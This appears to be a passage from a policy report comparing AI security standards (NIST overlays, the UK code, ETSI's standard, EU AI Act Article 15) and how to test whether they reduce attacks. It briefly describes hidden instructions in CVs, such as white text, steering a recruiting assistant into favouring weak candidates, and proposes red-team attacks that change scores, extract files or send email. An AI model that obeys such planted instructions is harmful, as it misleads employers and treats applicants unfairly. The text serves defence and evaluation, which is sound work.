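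NIST (2025) released a concept paper for the overlays in August. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that overlays are planned for generative AI, predictive AI and agents, and that NIST has separately asked for advice on securing agents. NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January and asked readers which other controls to include.

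The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed only one related publication, the reference work by Vassilev and colleagues. That work classifies attacks and defences, so it helps an employer describe a threat but doesn't specify which controls to install. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile gives broader guidance.

An organisation that already uses NIST's catalogue can add an overlay without setting up a second security programme. A small company that has never used it may find the British code's thirteen principles easier to start with. The two approaches would lead to many of the same measures, because the British code also builds on ordinary software security.

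### What the law requires

The UK code, the European standard and CISA's advice are all voluntary. When countries adopt a European standard, their standards bodies must publish it, but companies don't have to follow it. The Estonian catalogue's entry for the ETSI standard lists no related directive or regulation. A contract between two companies can still make the requirements binding, so an employer could insist on them when it buys an AI assistant.

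The UK government promised in January 2025 to introduce binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. Its September 2026 *Artificial intelligence update* lists no bill to introduce them.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act puts conventional and AI-specific security under the same legal duty. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against threats specific to AI, including data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

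The Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, so Article 15 would normally cover the recruiting assistant, but it doesn't apply yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

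Article 15 mainly binds the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. ETSI notes that the developers in its standard can be providers under the Act, and that an organisation running a system can become a provider by changing it. An employer that alters a purchased assistant should therefore check whether it has taken on the provider's duties.

In the meantime, existing European data protection law requires employers to protect applicants' personal data with security appropriate to the risk, whether a thief uses a stolen password or a hidden instruction. The delay to Article 15 leaves a larger gap when an attack exposes no personal data, such as when white text in an application gets a weak candidate an interview.

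### Whether the standards reduce attacks

The UK government expects its baseline requirements to reduce the number and impact of successful attacks, but neither its consultation response nor ETSI's announcement includes any measurement of this. In the announcement, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee responsible, said that organisations could have full confidence in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy and secure by design. His claim is much stronger than the standard, which repeats the UK's warning that some risk will remain.

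There is better evidence for some individual measures. Roy and colleagues, for example, found that simple precautions stopped most of the hidden instructions in their CVs from working. That supports one kind of precaution against one set of attacks, but it doesn't show that an organisation which adopts all thirteen principles will suffer fewer attacks. Many of the requirements concern training, documents and plans, and a company can meet these without making its assistant any harder to manipulate.

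Counting incidents would be a slow way to find out whether an AI security standard works. Suppose one company in 1,000 suffers a harmful attack on its AI each year, and the standard halves that rate. A one-year study would need about 47,000 companies that follow the standard and 47,000 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, companies that volunteer for a standard may have had better security to begin with.

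Red teams could produce useful evidence much sooner. They could attack companies' assistants before and after the companies adopt the standard, with the same time and freedom to adapt in each round, and record how often the attacks change a score, extract a file or send an email. Testing a comparison group that adopts the standard later would help separate the standard's effect from that of newer models. If the assistants still followed hidden instructions as often but could no longer send files out, the improvement would have come mainly from conventional security.
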